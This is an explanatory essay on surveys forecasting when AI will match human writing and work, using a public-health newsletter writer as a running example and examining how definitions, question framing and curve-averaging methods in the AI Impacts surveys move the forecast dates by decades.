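# When will language models write and relate to readers as well as people do? The forecasts and why they differ

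## What is being forecast, and how far apart the dates are

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. Researchers were estimating when AI would match people at writing, and at work in general, well before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known in late 2022. Their estimates are far apart. Some researchers hold that AI has already reached the level of a well-trained person. But in the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the combined answers give a 50% chance that machines could do every human occupation by 2098. In the previous round, that date was 2116.

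The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI. Much of the rest of the spread arises because they were predicting different things. To do the job of someone who writes a weekly newsletter about public health, for example, a machine would have to write prose that people choose to read, summarise studies, reports and hearings accurately, and keep the trust of the same readers for years, through mistakes, changes of mind and dull weeks.

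### As good as whom?

"Human-level" means as good as some group of people, so a forecast that doesn't specify the group has no definite meaning. The usual choices are typical adults, working professionals and the best people in the field.

The typical adult sets a low bar for prose. Most adults write nothing that strangers would read for pleasure, so a system could pass them with text that is merely clear and correct. The newsletter writer sets a professional bar, because her readers can unsubscribe with one click and mostly don't. A few writers, whose voice readers can recognise from a paragraph, set a higher bar still. The gap between the lowest bar and the highest could be wide. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a newsletter writer's list of his own forecasts, one reason for expecting later dates is that AI may improve much more slowly at the top of the human range, where there is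 less text to learn from.

Summaries raise a different difficulty, because "without error" is a stricter standard than human-level. Ordinary readers misread and misremember. Professionals do so less often and print corrections, and the best specialists also catch mistakes in the source itself. Suppose each weekly issue of the newsletter summarises ten sources, or 520 a year, and errors are independent. A system that gets one summary in twenty wrong makes about 26 errors a year, and about four issues in ten contain at least one. A system that gets one in a hundred wrong makes about five errors a year, and about nine issues in ten are clean, but its chance of a whole year without an error is only about half of one percent. Two forecasters who agree completely about the pace of AI could therefore give dates many years apart if one would accept the first system and the other demands a year without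 errors.

It is harder to choose a human comparison group for trust. Typical adults keep up relationships with family and friends, but few have done so with ten thousand strangers. Professional writers remember what they promised readers months ago, answer letters and admit when they were wrong, and the best keep an audience for decades. Whichever group is chosen, the standard takes time to check. It takes at least five years to show that a system has kept its readers for five years, so AI may become able to do this well before anyone can know that it can.

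Published forecasts also use different standards. AI Impacts, the research project behind the long-running survey, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring all of this at once puts HLMI well above the professional bar. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey of machine learning researchers, uses a looser standard, defining machines as "human-level" if they can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

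An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used the same term, high-level machine intelligence, for a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The shared name causes confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches this typical-human definition to results that Grace and colleagues obtained with a far more demanding one. Anyone relying on the review would think the surveyed researchers expected a modest achievement to take decades.

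### From a probability to a date

Forecasters call the event they are trying to date a milestone, and a careful forecast gives the probability of reaching it by each of several years. For example, respondents to the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years.

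The middle figure is the 50% year, by which the forecast gives even odds that the milestone has been reached. Headlines usually report only this number, which leaves out most of the forecast. The 2023 round put the 50% year for HLMI at 2047 but also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so people planning for either date could cite the same survey.

Most survey dates come from an aggregate forecast, a single probability curve that combines many people's answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The 50% year is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to use judgement both in fitting the curves and in combining them.

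Averaging can also produce a date that no forecaster believes in. If one forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2036 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, so the aggregate 50% year is 2036 even though neither thinks the chance is close to even. This matters for the HLMI date from Grace and colleagues, who found that the individual answers behind it varied widely.

Forecasts of feasibility also differ from forecasts of adoption. Feasibility means that AI could do a task if a well-resourced laboratory tried. For single tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count AI as capable if a leading laboratory could build the system in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. Adoption means that people or firms actually use AI for the work. The Astral Codex Ten post gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50%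 chance that it will be doing half of such jobs less than ten years after it becomes capable. Adding the two medians suggests the mid-2040s for adoption on that scale, though medians do not add exactly.

This distinction affects what counts as success for the newsletter. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. Some readers may trust a newsletter partly because a person with a name and a reputation writes it. If so, machines could fully meet the survey's definition while those readers stayed with the human writer, and the forecast would still count as correct.

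### The range

The newest large set of dates comes from the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey, which AI Impacts says included 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The answers were collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The year given a 50% chance was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, an odd gap that also appeared in earlier rounds. The date for all tasks has been getting closer, from 45 years ahead (2061) in the 2016 survey to 18 years ahead in the 2024 one.

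These answers are older than their publication date suggests, so they don't reflect what respondents learned from almost two years of further progress. Portfolio also reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which respondents were drawn. The 2042 date could still be right, but these two problems make it a poor guide to what the people building the most capable systems expect today.

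Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller and more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here AGI means a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% answered that it already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. Four people (3.9%) thought it could not be built. The sample is too small to give the exact percentages much weight, but it is striking that nearly half the respondents thought AGI was already here or less than two years away.

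Forecasts for a single piece of writing also tend to give early dates. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to write a New York Times bestseller before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

| Kind of forecast | When made | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large researcher survey, all tasks (Portfolio) | December 2024; published September 2026 | When machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
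| Same survey, all occupations (Portfolio) | December 2024; published September 2026 | When machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
| Large researcher survey, one writing milestone (Gizmodo) | October 2023 | When AI could write a New York Times bestseller | Before 2030 |
| Small researcher poll (Playtech) | October 2026 | When AI will match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22.3% say already; 24.3% say within two years |
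| One writer's forecast (Astral Codex Ten) | 2025 or 2026 | When AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Older expert survey (Müller and Bostrom) | Published 2016 | When AI could do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% around 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 |

Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and AI executives have published further dates, on yet other definitions.

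### Dates for something else

Each forecast in the table is for a proxy that overlaps with the newsletter writer's whole job but is easier to define. A bestseller requires prose that people want to read, but writing one doesn't require summarising a clinical trial correctly, and publicity helps to sell books. A forecast for 90% of knowledge-work jobs excludes one in ten, which could include hers. "All occupations" includes hers, but the date then depends on whichever occupation takes longest to automate.

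The proxies still put some limits on the answer. Call her three abilities together "the job". Anyone whose probabilities are consistent must accept, for any given year, that

P(every human task) ≤ P(the job) ≤ P(any one of the three abilities).

A machine that can do everything can do the job, and a machine that can do the job has each of the three abilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each ability an even chance of arriving by 2032. The chance of having all three by then is at most 50%, and would be only 12.5% if they arrived independently. The true figure is probably somewhere between, since better models tend to improve at several things at once. The 50% year for the job can be no earlier than the 50% year for the slowest ability, and it will usually be later. A date for good prose alone is therefore likely to be too early for the job.

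The date for every human task (HLMI), by contrast, is too late for writing, because it includes physical work that writing a newsletter doesn't require. The 2023 respondents expected 17 years to pass before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. If writing a bestseller stands in for writing good prose, the 2023 answers imply that machines will write well sometime between the late 2020s and 2047.

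Both ends of that range are uncertain. A bestselling novel may well be harder to write than a good weekly column, in which case the early end could be earlier still. At the late end, machines could meet the definition of HLMI and still lack the trust of readers who want a human author. Aggregate survey forecasts can also put a single task later than HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task. The same survey gave 27 years, or 2050, for solving long-standing problems in mathematics, three years after its date for an even chance that machines could do every task. Different random groups of respondents answered the two questions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, asks readers to treat its forecasts as rough estimates and to be wary of acting on the exact numbers.

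## When AI researchers expected machines to write well, and what happened

AI Impacts asks researchers about particular tasks, or milestones, as well as all human work. Five of the milestones resemble parts of the newsletter writer's job: writing a bestselling story, writing a good history essay, answering open-ended factual questions, answering factual questions that have no settled answer, and serving bank customers by phone. In the first survey, in 2016, respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years. That deadline passed in mid-2026, so we can now check some of the forecasts.

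The five milestones have different standards. The essay has to satisfy a high-school history teacher. Answers to open-ended questions, such as when home insurance covers a new roof, have to beat those of an expert who can also search the internet. Answers to unsettled questions, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, only have to be "good", with no comparison specified. Phone banking is the only milestone that involves dealing with people, and its standard includes how customers feel about the call.

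| Milestone | Decisive words | 50% year in 2016 (number of answers) | 50% year in later surveys | Probable move from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | A novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 (27) | 2034 in the 2019 survey; before 2030 in the 2023 survey | Later |
| History essay | "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 (42) | 2033 or sooner in the 2023 survey | Earlier |
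| Open-ended factual questions | "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)" | 2026 (38) | 2033 or sooner in the 2023 survey | Later |
| Unsettled factual questions | "good answers" where there are "no definite correct answers" | 2026 (47) | 2033 or sooner in the 2023 survey | Later |
| Phone banking | "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans" | 2024 (31) | 2033 or sooner in the 2023 survey | Earlier |

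The 2016 dates and wording come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Although 352 researchers took part, only a small random group was asked about each milestone, so the bestseller date is based on 27 people's answers. The 2023 dates are more reliable because each task received about 250 estimates, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace and colleagues list six tasks that the 2023 respondents put more than ten years away. None of the five is among them, so the 2023 forecast gives each at least a 50% chance of being achieved by 2033. Gizmodo's report puts the bestseller date before 2030.

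The last column is inferred from a chart in which Grace and colleagues rank the tasks by how far their dates moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They report that 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, so a task's place in the ranking should show whether its date moved earlier or later. At least one entry doesn't fit, because the occupation of retail sales appears near the bottom, among tasks that should have moved later, although they describe its date as moving earlier.

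For the 2024 round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives dates for all tasks and for all occupations, but none for single milestones. The date for all tasks came closer, but it may have little to do with the dates for writing milestones. In the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* found no statistically significant correlation between respondents' dates for human-level machine intelligence and their dates for milestones.

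### The bestseller came about twenty years closer

In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to take about as long to write a bestseller as to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. They gave a 50% chance of the first by 2049 and the second by 2050. In the 2019 survey, the 50% date for a bestseller was 2034.

The like-for-like change is larger, at about 25 years, because the 2019 team combined the answers by a different method, which turns the 2016 forecast into 2059 instead of 2049. The 2019 question was also stricter. In 2016, respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, whereas in 2019 they estimated when someone would have done it and made it public. The stricter question should have produced a later date, but the date moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the reason may be advances in language processing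 based on the transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team reworded so many questions that much of their data is not directly comparable with the other rounds. This matters less for the bestseller question, because the known change in wording would push the result in the opposite direction.

By 2023 the forecast date was before 2030. If the ranking is correct and the date moved later between 2022 and 2023, the 738 respondents in 2022 must have given an even earlier one. They answered between June and August 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So researchers had brought the date forward by about two decades before most people had used a chatbot that could write a story.

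They expected some kinds of writing to take longer. The 2023 respondents gave 19 years, or 2042, for a system that could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The later date presumably reflects the difficulty of the research, since the prose in such a paper is usually plainer than a novelist's. The newsletter writer's work falls somewhere between writing a novel and producing such a paper, because she has to be right about other people's studies but doesn't have to run her own.

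### Grading the milestones in 2026

The survey papers name no judges or tests for deciding whether these five milestones have been met. Anyone who grades them has to compare their wording with what LLMs can do, not with how widely people use LLMs, because the question was about feasibility.

The essay milestone is the easiest to judge. The survey's example question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it could answer questions like this with a fluent, organised essay, and any history teacher could check this by marking one. The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors, which is easier than it sounds because they look for passages copied from existing texts, and LLMs mostly produce new sentences. Respondents in 2016 are unlikely to have had in mind the separate software that tries to recognise AI writing. Early chatbots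 invented facts and references, and a careful teacher would have taken marks off for that, so it's hard to name the exact month machines reached this milestone. But they had very probably reached it by the end of 2023, two or three years before the date forecast in 2016.

The milestone on unsettled questions has a similar history, though it is less clear whether models have met it. A good answer about chiropractors sets out the known risks, explains how strong the evidence is and doesn't pretend to be certain. Current LLMs can usually do this, which is all the milestone's wording requires. But the wording doesn't specify who judges the answer, and a chiropractor and a neurologist might disagree about whether it is good. Of the five milestones, this one is closest to what the newsletter writer does every week. Her readers would probably expect her answers to be consistent as well as good,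 since they would notice if her advice in March contradicted her advice in January.

The milestone for open-ended questions is harder to judge because its wording requires a system to do better than an expert with internet access on *any* such question that a search engine could easily answer. Another of the survey's example questions is what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on. A chatbot with web search can give a useful answer in seconds, and for typical questions it may well match an electrician who has a few minutes to reply. But a system that gave one misleading answer in a hundred would still fail the milestone as literally worded. Machines have probably reached it for ordinary questions, but not demonstrably for all of them.

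The forecast date for phone banking, 2024, has passed, but it is unclear whether the forecast was right. A bank could settle the question by randomly assigning callers to a human operator or an AI system with the same access to accounts, then comparing how many problems each solved and how annoyed the callers were. Complaints about the automated systems banks already use are weaker evidence, because a bank may have installed a cheap system, while the survey asked about the best one a leading laboratory could build.

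Even a clear success in telephone banking would be little evidence that a model could keep readers. A call about a replacement card lasts a few minutes, and the caller may never speak to the same operator again. The newsletter writer's readers come back every week and remember what she told them, and none of the five milestones tests whether a model can keep readers like these.

### Good enough for the list, or on the list

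The bestseller forecast is the hardest to grade because the milestone and its usual summary describe different events. Respondents estimated when AI could write something "good enough" to make the bestseller list, but short summaries tend to omit "good enough". In the abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers predict when AI will outperform humans at "writing a bestselling book", and *Forecasting AI Progress* describes its result as a prediction that an AI will write a bestselling novel.

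The New York Times bestseller list reflects sales, which depend on much more than the text. A famous author starts with thousands of buyers, and a large publisher can pay for advertising and good positions in bookshops. An excellent machine-written novel from an unknown author might sell 300 copies, while a mediocre one with a celebrity's name on the cover might reach the list. Whether a book makes the list therefore doesn't prove whether it is good.

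Readers' attitudes make the two events even harder to connect. Some people would refuse to buy a novel if they knew a machine had written it, and others would buy it out of curiosity. An author could also use an LLM to write most of a bestseller without telling anyone, and the milestone would then go unrecorded.

The words "good enough" are also vague. They could mean as good as the best novel on the list, or only as good as the weakest one that got there without a famous author. The second reading may set a lower standard than many people associate with great fiction. The milestone also allows a short story, although the list ranks whole books. A respondent who pictured a ten-page story was forecasting a different achievement from one who pictured a 400-page novel, which has to keep its plot and characters consistent for much longer.

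A fair test of quality would hide the author and hold the marketing constant. A publisher could release several unsigned novels, some by people and some by AI, with similar covers and budgets, and compare their sales. Blind tests of fiction come closer to this than the bestseller list does, and they are a better way to grade the milestone than waiting for a book credited to a machine to make the list.

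### Were researchers late on everything?

Up to early 2022, researchers had been slightly too optimistic overall about how soon machines would reach milestones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. By the 2019 team's calculation, respondents to the 2016 survey had expected machines to reach about four milestones by January 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* counted two that they had reached. In July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published results for Pluribus, a program that beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker. In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari games.

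Researchers predicted dates that were too late for poker and Atari but too early for Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. They expected beating the best human players at Angry Birds to be the first milestone machines reached, around 2019, but it was not one of the two that the 2019 team counted as reached. All three games have a very clear test because the result is a score, so a clear test alone doesn't seem to make researchers' dates too late.

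The size of an error also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. The 2016 paper gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2025, which would make the researchers' forecast about five years too late. The 2019 team's method turns the same answers into late 2033, which would make the forecast more than thirteen years too late. Small differences in error between milestones therefore deserve little attention.

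The evidence that forecasts were too late is stronger for language tasks. Machines reached the milestone for writing essays, and probably the one for answering unsettled questions, two or three years before the dates researchers gave in 2016. Researchers also abandoned their first forecast of when a machine would write a bestseller. But their 2024 date for phone banking may prove too early.

Some forecasts may also look worse than others because success is easier to check. A forecast can be recognised as too late only once someone can tell that a machine has succeeded. A teacher can mark an essay in ten minutes, but a bank would need a large trial to show that customers find an AI operator no more annoying than a person. Successes that come sooner than forecast will therefore be noticed first on tasks that are quick to check, even if the forecasts for other tasks were just as late. It is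 unclear from the five milestones whether researchers are worse at predicting when machines will do clear tasks or whether their mistakes on those tasks are easier to see.

### Why some dates moved later

Even as LLMs improved, 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compared with their 2016 dates moved later. Only three moved earlier: the bestseller, the Putnam competition (from 2050 to 2033 or sooner) and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (from 2059 to 2045). The 18 appear to be the ones in the main chart of the 2016 paper, which include the history essay and phone banking. If so, researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave the essay a 50% year later than 2026, although ChatGPT had by then been writing such essays for almost a year.

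The design of the survey could produce this seemingly absurd result even if most respondents knew that chatbots could write essays. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in the questionnaire, whether or not its researchers thought machines had already done them. Half the respondents had to give the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who thought the essay task was already solved would answer 100% each time, and so would someone who was sure it was eight years away. Both sets of answers produce the same fitted curve, which always starts at zero probability on the day of the survey. A milestone that machines have already reached therefore still gets a future date, and that date tends to move later each time AI Impacts repeats the question.

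Poker is the clearest example. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of achieving the task by 2020, and Pluribus won in 2019. The 2023 questionnaire still included the task, but its method could only produce dates after October 2023, so the forecast had to move later whatever respondents thought of the progress between the two surveys.

The same drift could explain a surprising feature of the change between 2022 and 2023. Most of the tasks whose forecast dates seem to have moved later involve language or code, including transcribing speech, translating, writing simple Python programs and answering both kinds of factual question. Many of the tasks whose dates moved earlier were games or physical jobs, such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO. ChatGPT is unlikely to have made researchers more pessimistic about language tasks and more optimistic about physical ones.

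Another possible explanation is that respondents had decided a "good" answer, or one better than an expert's, was harder to produce than they had assumed. By late 2023 many of them had used LLMs and seen them confidently state false things. The direction of the changes fits both explanations. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for when AI could do all human tasks moved 13 years earlier, so the changes don't show that they thought AI in general was slowing down.

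Few respondents are likely to have thought in 2023 that AI could already write a bestseller, and a slightly later forecast for that task may mean very little. The two surveys were about fifteen months apart, so if respondents had said "about six years" both times, the forecast date would have moved more than a year later even though they expected the same wait.

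## Why the same researchers give dates half a century apart

The way AI Impacts asks its questions and combines the answers can move the date for a single milestone by several years. For all human work, changing the wording moves the date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the years were 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions within the same pool of researchers, so the later dates don't come from a more sceptical group.

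The gap has narrowed from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still longer than most careers. Either 2042 or 2098 could serve as a late limit for the newsletter writer's job, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues worded the two definitions almost identically. HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL requires that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to the same standard. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous".

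If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. An occupation might be more than that. The newsletter writer has to decide what deserves her readers' attention and stay consistent from year to year, and a list of her tasks could easily omit both. But "every task" ought to include them, and it is hard to see why machines would need another 69 years to do them.

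The gap is already present in the numbers that respondents typed, before any statistical processing. Adamczewski gives these median answers from the 2023 survey:

| What respondents estimated | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
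| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team doesn't either. But the 2023 paper lists several possible causes, some of which can be roughly tested using other answers from the same survey.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering about occupations may therefore have allowed for wars or economic collapse. Suppose that this was the only difference between the questions, and let d be the chance of such a disruption before 2051. Then

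P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ (1 − d) × P(HLMI by 2051 if there is no disruption).

The aggregate curves give about a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051 and just over 50% for HLMI, so d would have to be at least 60%. That means researchers would, on average, have to think that science will probably suffer a major setback by mid-century. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole does, so disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

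Slow progress in robotics is unlikely to be the main reason for the late FAOL dates. It could explain them if respondents pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but mostly mental work when they thought about tasks. But just before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked them to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Of these, only healthcare consists largely of hands-on work.

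The arts and media category includes writers and journalists, so a few respondents may have expected the newsletter writer to be among the last people a machine could replace, even though respondents to the same survey expected a machine-written bestseller before 2030. But the 39 answers could equally refer to actors or footballers. Computing may have come top because the respondents work in it and people tend to know the difficult parts of their own job best.

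Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the definition expressly excludes. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests a related reason, that respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job or expect someone to keep working. If full automation required deployment, one protected job would be enough to prevent it.

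If many respondents had reasoned like this, some of them should have answered "never", but very few did. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years. The average estimate of the time until a 90% chance of FAOL was about one million years, so at most about 1% of the people who gave an estimate can have said never. Misreading of this kind could still account for part of the gap, because others may have expected protected jobs to disappear after a century or two. But this explanation fits poorly with the occupations respondents named, since no law or custom reserves programming or chemistry for people.

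Grace and colleagues also suggest that thinking through particular jobs may have changed people's expectations. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name the occupation they thought would be automated last. Someone who has just named research mathematician will probably give the date for that job when asked about all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" without this preparation may just picture a very capable machine.

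This looks like the most plausible explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. AI Impacts could do so by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first and letting half of the FAOL group skip the questions about occupations. thezvi also asked for clarifying questions.

The HLMI date is easier to reconcile with what researchers expect of particular tasks. Respondents in 2023 dated 39 separate tasks, and none of the aggregate dates was later than 2050. An occupation that can't be automated until 2116 would have to depend on some ability much harder to automate than anything on that list, though the list may well lack some of the slow, social parts of a job, such as keeping readers for years. If people gave the later date after thinking about hard cases, one could argue that it is the better one, but the task dates count against this.

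### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks for forecasts in two ways, and each respondent gets only one kind of question throughout. With fixed-probabilities questions, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. With fixed-years questions, they estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years because of a mistake in an early survey, which AI Impacts has kept so that the results stay comparable.

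Fixed-years questions consistently produce later dates than fixed-probabilities questions, although the two should agree. Someone who says a milestone will reach a 50% chance in 20 years should also answer 50% when asked how likely it is within 20 years. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for HLMI was 2057 (34 years away) with fixed-years questions and 2040 (17 years away) with fixed-probabilities questions.

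The same framing effect appears in forecasts for single occupations. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when it asked other respondents when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or an earlier year. Adamczewski found an even larger discrepancy for later dates. The median answer for 2073 was a 90% chance, but at least 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 90% named a year before 2073.

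It isn't clear why this happens. Being asked about 50 years from now may make such a long wait seem reasonable, and people asked for three percentages may spread them out to seem cautious enough. Grace and colleagues don't know which kind of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight them equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two random groups of researchers who answered in different formats and whose forecasts were 17 years apart.

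The trend towards earlier dates doesn't depend on the format. In 2022 the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away, and both 2023 results put it closer than that.

### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts turns each person's three answers (for example, 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50) into a full curve, F(t), which gives the chance that the milestone arrives within t years. This lets it combine answers from people who gave different years and probabilities.

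For this it uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers, the shape k and the scale θ, fix each curve. The analysts choose the k and θ that make the curve's errors at the respondent's three points as small as possible, by minimising

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

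The analysts then average the n individual curves at every year:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

Averaging probabilities like this is a reasonable method, but it can make the 50% year very unstable when opinion is split.

Suppose 50 of 100 researchers are certain that a milestone will arrive in exactly 5 years, and the other 50 are certain that it will take exactly 100. Their average probability curve jumps from zero to 50% in year 5, stays there for 95 years and then jumps to 100%. If one person moves from the late camp to the early one, the curve reaches 51% in year 5, so the 50% year is 5. If one person moves the other way, the curve stays at 49% until year 100, so the 50% year is 100. One person's change of mind can therefore move the 50% year by 95 years.

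The answers about occupations resemble this example. Adamczewski looked at the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 on each respondent's curve, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. When he reran the original method, the average curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published figure is 2116) and 80% only in 2843. Because the curve is so flat, a few respondents changing their answers can move the 50% year by decades.

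The 50% year for FAOL moved 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116. Opinion did shift, since Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant change among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions. But because answers about FAOL split into two camps, the date could have moved this far even if few individuals changed their own forecast by anything like 48 years. The same caution applies to the further move to 2098. Answers about tasks don't split this way, so the HLMI date is less sensitive to small shifts in opinion.

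Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% chose "not much". Yet the middle 70% of estimates for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

### One forecast instead of two

Adamczewski proposed combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, weighting them equally. In his analysis of the 2023 data, the chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting these two dates instead of only the year when the chance reaches 50%, which is 2073.

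He also shows how far apart individual researchers are, which the single date of 2047 does not show. A quarter of them thought full automation had almost no chance (1% or less) of arriving by 2048, while the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half gave probabilities from 25% to 100%.

He combines the questions partly because people who cite the survey tend to leave one of them out. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

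The combined forecast corrects this bias, but its meaning depends on what caused the gap. Averaging the answers about tasks and occupations makes sense if both describe the same event, just as AI Impacts already averages over fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. But if some people who answered about occupations were forecasting adoption, the combined curve mixes forecasts of two different events and doesn't give a proper date for either. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement.

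He has very low confidence in another of his changes, taking the median probability for each year instead of the average. In the example with two camps, the median would be even more unstable, because it would fall within whichever camp had one more member, regardless of the other camp's answers. Averages have a different weakness: they barely change when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second lowers her answer to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%, although she now thinks the event is about ten times less likely.

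The geometric mean of the odds would change more, falling from 3.2% to 1.0%. But it can't be used when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. There seems to be no method that everyone should accept, and a forecast that changes a lot between reasonable methods should carry less weight.

### Who answered

In 2023 AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) took the survey. It offered each person $50 after a small trial showed that payment brought in many more replies. In 2024, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). The analysts then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

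About 15% of the researchers invited to take part in Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) responded. One reader objected that the results may be unrepresentative, since researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. In a long reply to such criticisms on the AI Impacts blog, Grace cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but would predict only about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

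A normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, but Grace gives more direct evidence against it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. The median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was the same among respondents who had thought little about advanced AI's effects on society as in the whole sample.

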